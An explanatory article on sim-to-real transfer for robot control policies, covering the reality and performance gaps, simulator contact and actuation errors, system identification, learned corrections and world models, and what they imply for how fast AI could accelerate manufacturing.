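# Sim-to-real transfer and how fast AI could accelerate robotics and hardware manufacturing

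## What is sim-to-real transfer, and how is it tied to the speed of manufacturing?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control program in a computer simulation, then running it on a physical robot. Engineers use it for drones, walking machines and robot arms, largely because simulated robots are inexpensive to run and don't need repairs after a fall. Sim-to-real transfer also affects how fast industry could build and use robots. Computers can do some of the development work far faster than people with hardware can, and robots can take over factory labor only if their control programs still work outside the simulator.

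In *FetchMan*, a recent example, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a child-sized humanoid robot, to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using only simulated houses. First, a hand-written script that could read every object's exact position from the simulator fetched bowls in about 150,000 scenes. This produced roughly 650 hours of robot experience in about 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor (GPU). The team then trained a neural network to imitate the script using camera images, and improved it by trial and error, still in simulation. The finished network fetched the bowl in 83 of 100 simulated tests. On the physical robot, in rooms not used in training, it succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts (73%).

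### Policies, simulators and training

Roboticists call such a network a policy. A policy turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. The bowl-fetching policy takes in two camera images and measurements of the robot's posture. It outputs 15 numbers ten times a second, which set how fast to walk and turn, how high to hold the body, and where to put the waist, arm and gripper. A separate, ready-made controller converts the walking commands into leg movements.

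A simulator is a program that calculates how the objects in a scene will move. It takes their current positions and speeds, along with a motor command, and uses equations of motion to calculate where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later, then repeats the process. If the policy uses cameras, the simulator must also draw the image each camera would record.

Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, they collect examples of the task done well, either by a script or by a person steering the robot by remote control, and adjust the network until its commands match the examples. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts the task itself. A formula gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Rayyan and colleagues needed both. With imitation alone, the success rate in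 simulation stalled at 67%, and going from 50,000 to 150,000 examples made no measurable difference. They blame the script, which switched between walking, reaching and gripping according to an internal counter that the policy has no access to. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 for anything else, raised the success rate to 83%.

Part of the attraction of simulation is speed. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of humanoids at once on a single gaming GPU to train a walking policy in 15 minutes. The policy coped with rough ground and random shoves. The usual alternative, collecting remote-controlled demonstrations on real hardware, takes months, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*.

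Simulators can also return a robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state, which no laboratory can do. Rayyan and colleagues ran each task eight times from an identical starting state and reinforced the attempts that beat the group's average. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) saved snapshots of the simulation whenever a robot reached a new stage of opening a door, and restarted later practice from those snapshots. Without them, the training never got past grasping the handle.

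Their finished policy opened real doors 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert operators and 60% for novices who steered the same robot through a virtual-reality headset. The operators could not feel the spring in the handle, so the result doesn't show how the policy compares with people using their own hands. But it does show that a policy trained in simulation can do better than the human demonstrations that engineers would otherwise have to collect.

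### The reality gap and the performance gap

No simulator matches the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two things that are easy to confuse.

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one in physics, sensing, actuation (how the motors respond to commands) and system design. An incorrect friction value in the simulator, for example, is part of the gap in physics. The survey defines that part of the gap as the average mismatch between what the simulator predicts and what actually happens, across all the situations the real robot encounters and the actions it takes in them.

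The performance gap is the difference between one policy's results in simulation and the same policy's results on the real robot:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its expected return, the total reward it collects in a run, averaged over many runs. The subscripts show whether the runs are in the simulator or in reality. The vertical bars mean absolute value, so a policy that does better in reality than in simulation also has a gap. In full, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at time step t, Σ adds up the steps of a run, E is the average over runs, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

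If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discounting, the expected return is the success rate. The bowl-fetching policy then has a performance gap of |0.83 − 0.733|, or about 10 percentage points. The standard errors are 3.8 points for the simulated rate and 8.1 for the real one, so the gap is only slightly larger than its own standard error, and 30 real-world trials are too few to rule out a gap of zero.

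The size of the gap depends on the policy as well as on the simulator, as three policies trained with the same simulator show. After the imitation stage and before any reinforcement learning, the bowl-fetching policy scored 67% in simulation and 56.7% in reality. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced the ready-made network that processes its camera images with a different one, the policy scored 42% in simulation and failed all ten real attempts. Another variant, which commanded absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current position, scored 45% in simulation and also failed all ten real attempts. Ten trials are few (a policy with a true success rate of 30% would fail all ten about once in 35 such tests), but two drops this large are hard to attribute to chance.

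A small performance gap does not by itself make a policy useful. A robot that drops every bowl in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero, so researchers have to report the real success rate alongside the gap.

Zero-shot transfer means running a simulation-trained policy on a real robot with no further training there. The term applies whether or not the robot succeeds at its task, so the two variants that never fetched a bowl were also zero-shot transfers.

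### Why a crude simulator can be good enough

Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator can't copy reality exactly and doesn't need to. The policy has to tolerate the differences, and it often does because it keeps measuring and correcting as it runs.

A policy that adjusts each movement to the remaining distance can work even when the simulator is badly wrong. Suppose a robot has to bring its hand to a mark, and x is the remaining distance. At each step the policy commands a movement of k times x, and the motor moves the hand b times that far, so the remaining distance becomes (1 − bk)x. The simulator assumes b = 1, but the real motor responds more strongly, with b = 1.5. A robot that planned the whole movement in advance and carried it out without feedback would overshoot by 50%. If the policy uses k = 0.5, each step halves the remaining distance in the simulator and reduces it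 to a quarter on the real robot, so the hand still closes in on the mark.

With k = 1.5, the hand overshoots each time in the simulator, but the error still halves at every step, so this policy settles as quickly as the gentler one. On the real robot, 1 − bk is −1.25, so the error grows by a quarter at every step until the arm hits something. The engineers could not have predicted this from the simulated scores.

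Control theorists have long known that this happens in general. Ben Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, notes that two systems with nearly identical behavior can perform completely differently once a controller feeds measurements back into them, and that very different systems can end up looking the same. Recht cites a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one. *Modelling for Robust Feedback Control of Fluid Flows* (2015) argues that a model can be good enough for designing a controller even if it is a poor simulation, and that a good simulation can be a poor basis for a controller. A model has to be accurate about whatever matters for the task, and engineers usually cannot tell in advance what that is. Recht says no one knows how accurate a simulator needs to be overall.

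### What this has to do with the speed of manufacturing

Nobody can predict which errors will matter, so engineers find out by trying. Seo and colleagues describe the resulting cycle: train a policy in simulation, run it on the robot, see what goes wrong, correct the simulator, and train again until the policy is reliable. The training runs at computer speed and gets faster with better chips and algorithms, but the tests on the robot do not.

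Suppose each cycle takes eight hours of training and eight hours of tests on the robot. Cutting the training to 15 minutes roughly halves the cycle. Making the training another ten times faster shortens the remaining cycle by less than 3%, because nearly all of that time is spent on robot tests.

Physical tests also take a long time, because measuring a success rate reliably requires many trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a policy succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. Narrowing it to about two points either way takes 1,030 trials. Rayyan and colleagues generated about 100 simulated fetches a minute on one GPU, so 1,030 would take about ten minutes. Each simulated fetch lasted about 16 seconds on average, so one physical robot would need about four and a half hours for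 the motion alone, and someone would have to put the bowl back after each trial. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but people have to build and maintain it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) adds that failures on hardware are slow to identify and costly to recover from. World Labs has an interest in saying so because it builds simulated worlds for robot training, but the calculation above also suggests that physical testing is slow.

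Simulation therefore speeds up robotics to the extent that it can stand in for physical trials, and that depends on the performance gap.

The gap matters again once robots reach the factory. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that labor has always limited physical production because factories can make more machines but not more workers to run them. Robots could remove that limit if they could do the workers' jobs. Binder thinks robots are held back by control rather than hardware, and points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he says that today's robot hands fall well short of human ones and that humanoids break down too often to be economical. Better control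 policies are most of what factories need if Binder is right, but if Lee is right, factories will also need better hardware.

Factory work requires far more reliability than a demonstration in which a robot fetches a bowl. If a job has ten steps, each step succeeds 73.3% of the time and the robot can't retry failed steps, it finishes the job 4.5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 99% of the time.

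Estimates of how fast production could grow usually take the form of a doubling time, the time in which a quantity such as the number of robots or total physical output doubles. If a quantity grows at a steady continuous rate g, then after t years it has multiplied by e^(gt), and setting this equal to 2 gives

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Binder estimates that fully automated industry could double its output in roughly one year. A one-year doubling time corresponds to a g of 0.693, though output rises by 100% over that year, not 69.3%, because the growth compounds. Ten doublings multiply the starting quantity by 1,024.

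Robot output could double every year in factories full of human workers, so a short doubling time does not imply that machines can manage without people. Self-sustaining production is a stricter condition, in which machines make, power and repair all their own parts, chips and factories with no human labor. This definition follows one that Cotra proposed in early 2026 for a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems, meaning one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up the buildings that house them, and keep the power plants running.

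Cotra's test depends on what the machines do as well as what they can do. If robots could run a power plant but people still run it, production is not yet self-sustaining. The same is true if robots do 99% of the work at a mine but, as Lee puts it, a person has to be there for the remaining 1%. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the supply chain and nobody can be sure how replaceable those people are.

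## Why do policies that work in simulation fail on real robots?

During training, a policy can learn to rely on anything the simulator gets wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues find such errors in all four parts of the reality gap: physics (which they call dynamics), sensing, actuation and system design.

### Dynamics

Most simulators model a robot as rigid parts connected by ideal joints. Real parts bend and vibrate under load, joints have some play, and many of the objects that robots handle are soft. A policy trained only on rigid objects can behave unpredictably when the robot grips a soft one.

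Even if the equations are right, the numbers in them can be wrong. Take a robot that has to slide a block to a mark on a table. Friction slows the block at a rate μg, where g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, which depends on the two surfaces. A block released at speed v therefore stops after

d = v² / (2μg)

Suppose the robot lets go of the block at 1 m/s. If μ is 0.4 in the simulator, the block slides 12.7 cm, so training produces a policy that releases it 12.7 cm before the mark. If μ is 0.6 on the real table, the block stops after 8.5 cm, about 4 cm short. The robot would have had to release it at 1.22 m/s to reach the mark. A robot that kept a finger on the block and watched the mark could correct the error as it pushed, but this one can't affect the block after letting go.

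A policy can fail on a real robot because the simulator got an object's physical properties wrong. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares policies on the same tabletop tasks in simulation and on a real arm. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One of them, GR00T N1.7, put an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones. The paper attributes this drop largely to the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place.

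Few simulators include the battery. A motor's maximum torque depends on the voltage it receives, and the voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), Ongan, Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. During the jump, the mechanical power at the joints peaked at 2.11 kilowatts and the battery fell to 34.7 volts. Before the team modeled this drop, the jump drew so much current that the robot's electronics lost power. After they added the drop to the simulator and penalized voltages below 40 volts in the reward, this did not happen in any hardware trial. Drones have a similar problem, because their available thrust falls as the battery discharges and falls further under heavy load (*Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor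 Flight*, 2026).

Robots also change with use. Gears wear, joints loosen and motors heat up, so a policy that worked when the robot was new can gradually perform worse.

### How simulators approximate contact

Simulating a robot that touches nothing is comparatively easy. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) puts the time needed to calculate a complex humanoid's acceleration in free motion at a few microseconds. Contact is much harder to simulate because the forces come from microscopic bumps that deform and interlock. Nobody can simulate these directly at the scale of a robot, according to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026), so simulators use two simpler rules instead.

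The first rule, the Signorini condition, keeps objects from passing through each other. Let f be the force with which two touching surfaces push each other apart, and s the speed at which they separate. Then

f ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and f × s = 0

Surfaces in contact can push on each other but not pull, and they stop pushing as soon as they separate. Coulomb's law limits the friction force between them to μf, where μ is the coefficient of friction and f is the force pressing them together. The surfaces stick together until friction reaches that limit, then slide, with friction acting against the motion.

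Contact between objects can change abruptly. For example, a slightly harder push can switch a contact from sticking to sliding. The simulator has to work out the state of every contact at once, because each one affects the others. Solving this exactly is slow and sometimes fails. Training can take billions of simulation steps, so most simulators solve an easier version of the problem.

Beker and colleagues describe side effects of two simplifications in MuJoCo and Drake, two widely used simulators. One loosens the Signorini condition for sliding contacts, so a box pushed across a table rises off it while it slides. The other makes contacts slightly soft, so a pen held between two fingers slowly slips down, however hard the fingers squeeze. PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, uses an approximation in which friction depends on the direction of sliding. When Le Lidec and colleagues tested this kind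 of approximation, a cube that should have slid straight veered to one side. Bullet, an engine from computer graphics, can stop before it has finished solving for the contact forces if it reaches its iteration limit, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021).

Simulator errors can lower a policy's simulated score as well as raise it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test in which a policy correctly placed a can in a basket. PhysX then detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, although the two were not touching. It removed the overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which accelerated the can from 0.2 to 22 m/s and threw it out of the basket. The benchmark counted this as a failure of the policy. Events of this kind occurred in 40 of the same policy's 44 failures on five container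 tasks. The team traced the false contacts to a threshold in the collision-detection code. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

### Why small contact errors matter more for handling objects than for flight

In flight, a small error in the simulator usually causes a small error in the motion. If a hovering drone's motors produce 5% more thrust than they did in simulation, the drone accelerates upward at about 0.5 m/s² and is 2.5 mm too high after a tenth of a second. Its controller has time to detect the error and reduce the thrust before anything goes wrong.

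When a robot fits parts together, an error of that size can decide whether the task succeeds. In *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm put gears on shafts with a total clearance of 0.5 mm. A gear held straight slides onto the shaft if its center is within 0.25 mm of the shaft's center. Otherwise, it lands on the end and stops. The drone's harmless error is ten times larger than this tolerance. A robot can still search for the right position by moving the gear around, but then success depends on how the parts slide and catch on each other, which simulators get wrong.

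A robot also controls an object only through its points of contact with it. If a grip that holds in simulation slips on the real robot, the policy's later commands move the hand without the object.

### Sensing

Simulated sensor readings are usually too clean. Many depth cameras, for example, estimate distance by matching points between images from two lenses. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), a study of a four-legged robot called ANYmal, reports that this matching fails around the edges of objects, on some surfaces and at close range, leaving holes in the depth image. The researchers found it impractical to simulate the matching, so they added holes and blur to the simulated depth images. Color cameras have other flaws that simulators often omit, such as lens flare and the skewed shapes that appear when a camera records each row of pixels at a slightly different time. A policy trained on images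 without these flaws may not recognize an object in a real room that it recognized in simulation.

Many simulators add noise by giving every reading an independent random error drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a fixed width. Real errors vary with distance, lighting, motion and material, and they often persist from one image to the next. If errors are independent, a policy can make the typical error ten times smaller by averaging 100 readings. But averaging doesn't help if a surface leaves the same hole in all 100 images, and a policy trained only on Gaussian noise wasn't trained to handle such holes.

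### Actuation

Most simulators model a motor as if it delivered the commanded torque instantly. In a real motor, the current takes time to build up, and the supply voltage limits how large it can get. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) compares the result to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through but weakens and delays fast ones.

Commands also take time to reach the motor. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) puts this delay at 3 milliseconds for one robot leg. That is 0.6% of a cycle for a leg that swings twice a second, but 15% of a cycle for a vibration at 50 cycles a second. A correction that arrives late enough pushes in the wrong direction and makes the shaking worse.

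Gears have backlash, a small gap between the teeth that the motor has to cross each time it reverses before the joint moves. The motor's drive electronics also round off very small commands, so delicate movements can be jerky or not happen at all.

The motor's firmware, the built-in software that turns a target position into electrical current, can contain filters and limits that the manufacturer does not disclose. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) lists several corrections that firmware can add to the commanded torque, including one for friction. As a result, the motor may not do exactly what the policy commands, for reasons that the robot's users cannot look up.

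### System design

The remaining differences come from how engineers set up the robot and its training. Messages arrive on time in a simulator, but on a real robot some arrive late or get lost, and many robots slow to a stop if the gap between messages lasts too long. Engineers also program real robots with virtual walls that the arm may not cross. Simulations rarely include these measures, so a policy can keep commanding a movement that the safety software blocks.

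Training in a simulator can also start from states that nobody could set up in a laboratory, such as an object in midair with an exact position and speed. Such resets can make training much easier, as the saved snapshots did for Xue and colleagues' door-opening robot, but the policy then trains on a different mix of situations from the one it will meet in use. The reward may also rely on information available only in the simulator, such as the exact force of every collision, so a control method that needs to calculate the reward while it runs cannot do so on the real robot.

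### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training favors whatever behavior scores best in simulation, whether it scores well because it is good or because the simulator is inaccurate. As a result, policies tend to exploit the simulator's errors.

Suppose 100 different gaits would each carry a real robot 900 mm, and the simulator's estimate for each gait has a random error with a standard deviation of 100 mm. The gait with the highest estimate will appear to cover about 1,150 mm on average, although it is no better than the other 99. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimation the simulation optimization bias and warn that the resulting behavior can damage the robot.

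*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) documents a clear case of this failure in a small four-legged robot. Two numbers determined the robot's gait, and each gait was scored by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten optimization runs averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the real robot, where the standard deviation was 425 mm. The main cause was the simulator's contact model, which did not reproduce how the feet slipped.

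The gaits varied by only two numbers, so the researchers could map the whole range with 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The map from simulation had four regions of high scores, while the map from the real robot had only one important region. Still, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both. The simulator was accurate enough to find a good gait, but the optimizer selected other gaits that scored higher because of the simulator's errors.

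Tang and colleagues faced the same problem in assembly, because simulated parts can sink into each other. They discarded training attempts in which the overlap exceeded 1 mm and reduced the reward for smaller overlaps. Success in simulation rose from at most 40% to at least 84.9%, even when they counted only insertions with almost no overlap.

Policies can also fail when they are trained in a world model, a neural network that predicts a robot's motion in place of a physics engine. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained several world models on a published recording of ANYmal walking, which contains no falls. Policies trained in them fell or stood still when run in a conventional physics simulator. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the published network on data from that simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original over one step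 and over eight, yet 13 still produced policies that failed. Singh did not use a real robot, but the result suggests that accurate short-term predictions are not enough to make a simulator reliable for training policies.

### Which errors can better measurement remove?

Measurement works well for quantities that stay the same. Engineers can weigh the bin, time the motor's delay, and push the block across the real table once to calculate μ = v²/(2gd), which gives 0.6. Roboticists call this process system identification.

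Measuring physical parameters more accurately does not help when the simulator's equations have the wrong form. If a simulator lets every gripped object slip slowly, no friction coefficient will hold a pen still, so engineers have to change the contact model. Wear changes the robot itself, so a measurement that was correct in January may be wrong by June, and engineers have to repeat it.

Surfaces also vary from place to place and collect dust and debris. If μ ranges from 0.55 to 0.65 across the table, the block can stop anywhere between 7.8 and 9.3 cm, and a simulator with a single value for μ can't predict where. Engineers can instead vary the friction during training, a method called domain randomization, so that the policy learns to handle the whole range.

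Even a perfect model could not predict chaotic motion, such as turbulent air around a drone, for long, because tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every second, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends a useful prediction by only one second. The drone therefore has to keep measuring and correcting its motion as it flies.

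## How can a simulator be brought closer to the real robot?

Engineers can measure some properties directly, such as the weight of a plastic bin, but they can't easily measure the friction inside a robot's knee. They can estimate it by recording how the real knee moves and finding the friction value that makes the simulated knee move the same way. If no value works, they can add a neural network that corrects the remaining error. They can also rebuild a particular room or table in the simulator from images, or replace the physics engine with a network trained on recordings.

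### Fitting parameters to recorded motion

For system identification, engineers usually send the robot a series of commands and record how its joints move. They then replay the same commands in the simulator, and an optimizer searches for the parameters that minimize the average squared difference between the two motions:

E(p) = (1/T) Σ ‖q_real(t) − q_sim(t, p)‖²

Here p is the list of parameters, and q_real(t) and q_sim(t, p) are the joint positions of the real and simulated robots at time step t. The expression ‖…‖² adds up the squared errors of all the joints at one time step, and Σ adds up these totals over the T recorded steps.

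Bjelonic and colleagues used this method on ANYmal and other legged robots. They held each robot's body still in the air and swung its joints back and forth at a gradually rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. For a robot with 12 joints, they fitted 49 parameters: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. The optimizer ran 4,096 simulations at once with different parameters, then picked new parameters close to those that gave the smallest errors. The fitting took 10 to 24 hours on one gaming GPU. Policies trained with the fitted parameters worked on the real robots. When the training reward also penalized energy losses, ANYmal used 32% less energy to cover a given distance than it had with earlier methods.

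The fitted values sometimes differ from what an engineer would measure on a workbench. For a single motor turning known weights, the fitted inertia was within 2% to 15% of the calculated values. For one hip joint on a complete robot, the fitted inertia was about four times what the motor and its firmware would account for. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the whole robot rather than testing its motors separately.

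Different combinations of parameters can also produce the same result. Suppose the block from the earlier example slides 12.7 cm, and the engineers know neither its release speed nor its friction. A speed of 1 m/s with μ = 0.4 and a speed of 1.22 m/s with μ = 0.6 both fit this distance. The engineers can tell these apart by timing the slide, because the first block takes 0.25 seconds to stop and the second takes 0.21. Similarly, if the optimizer for a robot joint can also adjust the strength of the motor's position control, it can double that strength along with the inertia and damping, and the joint will move almost exactly as before. Bjelonic and colleagues avoided this by treating the control settings as known.

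Engineers can also choose motions that make the parameters easier to tell apart. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) describes a way to plan such motions. On the Booster K1 humanoid, parameters estimated from these motions predicted new real movements more accurately.

System identification needs little data. *REALM* (2025), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, used only three recorded trajectories to fit the arm's control parameters. But neither fitting parameters nor measuring them directly can correct the simulator's equations if they have the wrong form.

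### Learning a correction

A neural network can add effects that the simulator's equations leave out. It can correct the simulator's output, meaning the predicted next state of the robot, or its input, meaning the command:

output correction: next state = f(s, a) + g(s, a)

input correction: next state = f(s, a + h(s, a))

Here f is the simulator, s is the robot's current state, a is the command, and g and h are the networks. Suppose a real motor moves the hand 1.5 times as far as the simulated motor does. An input correction would learn to increase each command by half, so h = 0.5a, and the simulated hand would then move as far as the real one.

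In an influential early version, *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced the simulator's motor model with a small network trained to predict the torque of ANYmal's motors. Its inputs were a joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, both at the current moment and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds. The team recorded each of ANYmal's 12 identical motors 400 times a second, so less than four minutes of movement produced over a million samples.

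On movements produced by the trained walking policies, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-meters, compared with 5.74 for a model of an ideal motor with no delay. Policies trained with the ideal motor model fell before completing a step, as did policies trained with a conventional motor model that the researchers had spent more than a week tuning. With the learned model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record. However, training the network required measured torques, and many humanoids have no reliable torque sensors.

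Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, avoided torque measurements by learning an input correction from the robot's motion. Their method has four steps:

1. Train policies in simulation to copy human movements, such as kicks and jumps.
2. Run the policies on a Unitree G1 and record the commands and the resulting motion, using the robot's own sensors and a motion-capture system that tracks its position in the room.
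3. Put the simulated robot in a recorded state and replay the recorded commands. Use reinforcement learning to train a network that adjusts the commands, rewarding it for matching the recorded motion and penalizing large adjustments.
4. Add the finished network to the simulator and continue training the policies there.

The policies then run on the real robot without the correction network. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network weakens the leg commands until the simulated robot can only make jumps that the real one can make. The policy then has to learn to jump with weaker motors, as it must on the real robot.

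The team first compared the methods using a second simulator, Isaac Sim, in place of the real robot. After one second of replayed commands, the average body-position error was 81 mm with no correction, 78 mm after system identification, 68 mm with an output correction and 38 mm with an input correction. When the replay lasted only a quarter of a second, the input correction made almost no difference. The output correction fitted its training data too closely, and its errors grew during longer movements. System identification in this test chose values for mass, center of mass and control strength from a short preset list, and it did not fit friction or delay, whereas Bjelonic and colleagues fitted both. The results therefore don't show that learned corrections beat careful system identification.

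Collecting data on the real robot was difficult because energetic motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints in simulation had taken more than 400 recorded movements, so Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints on the real robot, using 100 recorded movements. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball celebration that was not in the training data.

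In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a correction for the G1's whole body from 6.5 minutes of ordinary walking, without motion capture. Motors of the same type share one network, which reduces the data needed. The recordings include contact with the ground because a motor's friction depends on its load, and motion in the air would not reveal this.

Contact data creates another problem when the simulator's contacts are slightly soft. The foot has to sink a little into the floor before the floor pushes back, and raising the robot by 2 mm roughly halves the force. If a replay starts at the wrong height, the network learns to compensate for the bad start rather than for the motors. The team therefore trained other networks to estimate, from the robot's joint and motion sensors, where to place the simulated foot to produce the right force. In a test that used a modified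 simulator as the "real" robot, the robot stayed up for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs with these networks, up from 49.8%.

On the physical robot, policies trained with the correction used 20% less torque when running and had 43% less error when pulling with a specified force than policies trained in the uncorrected simulator with randomized robot parameters. At a commanded speed of 3 m/s, the policy trained without the correction overheated the motors within seconds, while the one trained with it kept running. In a test of jumping as high as possible, the robot fell on landing if its policy was trained without the correction and landed safely if it was trained with it. A correction learned from walking can therefore carry over to other movements, at least when the same motors cause the error.

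Fey and colleagues acknowledge that their correction misses interactions between motors and the effects of motor temperature. Temperature changes over minutes, but the network receives only the last 60 milliseconds of joint data. *World Translation* (2026) points out that such corrections assume recent observations contain enough information to infer what the sensors don't measure. If two motors have behaved identically so far but one is about to overheat, the network will give both the same correction.

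### Rebuilding a real scene from images

A robot that handles objects also needs an accurate simulation of its surroundings. In real-to-sim reconstruction, engineers build a simulated copy of a particular scene from photographs, video or other sensor data. They have to recover four things:

- **Geometry:** Software can calculate a scene's shape by comparing photographs from different positions. Newer neural networks can generate a complete 3D object from a single image by guessing the hidden side.
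- **Joints:** The simulator needs to know which parts move and how, such as where a cabinet door has its hinge. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, networks can make a reasonable first guess from images, but the results still differ considerably from reality. The task is especially hard if nobody opens the door during the recording.
- **Physical properties:** Images give only indirect clues to weight and friction. A perfect picture of the plastic bin in the earlier example would not have shown that it was lighter than the simulated one.
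- **Appearance:** The simulator has to draw the scene from viewpoints that the original camera never had. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a large number of soft-edged colored blobs and adjusts them until the drawn images match the photographs.

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstruction to adapt vision-language-action models to a new workspace. These models are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Software turns about a minute of handheld video into a Gaussian-splat scene, finds the robot in it, and uses the robot's known shape to work out the scale and position of everything else. A generative model creates each movable object from a few photographs, and the team scales it to its real size.

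The physics engine simulates only the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface. The rest of the reconstruction serves as a background image. A language model converts an instruction such as "put the fruits on the plate" into goals for a conventional planning program, which works out how to grasp and move the objects. The system varies 50 planned demonstrations to make many more, discards about two thirds of the new attempts because they fail or look physically implausible, and renders camera images for the rest.

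The researchers first tested how closely the reconstruction matched reality. They trained three kinds of policy on 100 real demonstrations per task, collected by remote control, then ran the policies in both environments. The tasks were putting a block into a bowl and putting a banana and a peach on a plate. Each policy had 15 real trials per task. Success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than in reality, except that one policy, SmolVLA, did equally badly in both on the fruit task. But the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality.

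Each of the 15 trials counts for 6.7 percentage points, so these gaps amount to only one or two trials. They may run in this direction because the policies were trained on real images, which made the simulation the unfamiliar environment. A policy trained in the simulation could well do better there than in reality.

The second experiment measured what training on generated demonstrations gained. The team trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, on either real or generated demonstrations and tested them on the real robot:

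| Task | Model | 100 real demonstrations | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl | π0.5 | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 14 of 15 (93.3%) |
| Block into bowl | SmolVLA | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
| Fruit onto plate | π0.5 | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Fruit onto plate | SmolVLA | 4 of 15 (26.7%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

Each of the three improvements is a single extra success, so the results suggest the generated data was about as useful as the real data, not better. It also took ten times as many generated demonstrations as real ones. Unnecessary wrist rotations and detours made each generated demonstration less useful.

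The system mainly saved human labor. It took 36 minutes on the block task and 95 minutes on the fruit task to produce its first finished demonstration, but only a few seconds for each one after that. It became faster than remote control after 73 demonstrations of the block task and 168 of the fruit task. Most of the time it took was computer time, and the human work of scanning, calibrating and writing an instruction did not increase with the number of demonstrations.

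Sato and colleagues assume that the scene stays still and the objects are rigid, so their method does not yet cover cloth, cables or drawers. Longer tasks are also harder to plan. The planner succeeded every time with the block but only 62% of the time with the fruit.

### Learning the whole simulator from data

A world model learns from recordings how cloth and rope move, so it does not need equations for them. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built world models that predict video for a two-armed robot in six real tasks: grasping a mug, threading a rope through clips, collecting a rope, pushing a T-shaped block, packing a box and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. They also built one for a version of the T-pushing task in MuJoCo.

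For each real task, one person spent about six hours recording roughly 600 episodes of the robot moving objects around. One network learned to compress the camera images, and a second learned to predict the next compressed image from the previous ones and the robot's commands. Each prediction became part of the input for the next one. Training took about 18 hours on one data-center GPU. The model produced 15 images a second on a gaming GPU and remained stable for more than ten minutes.

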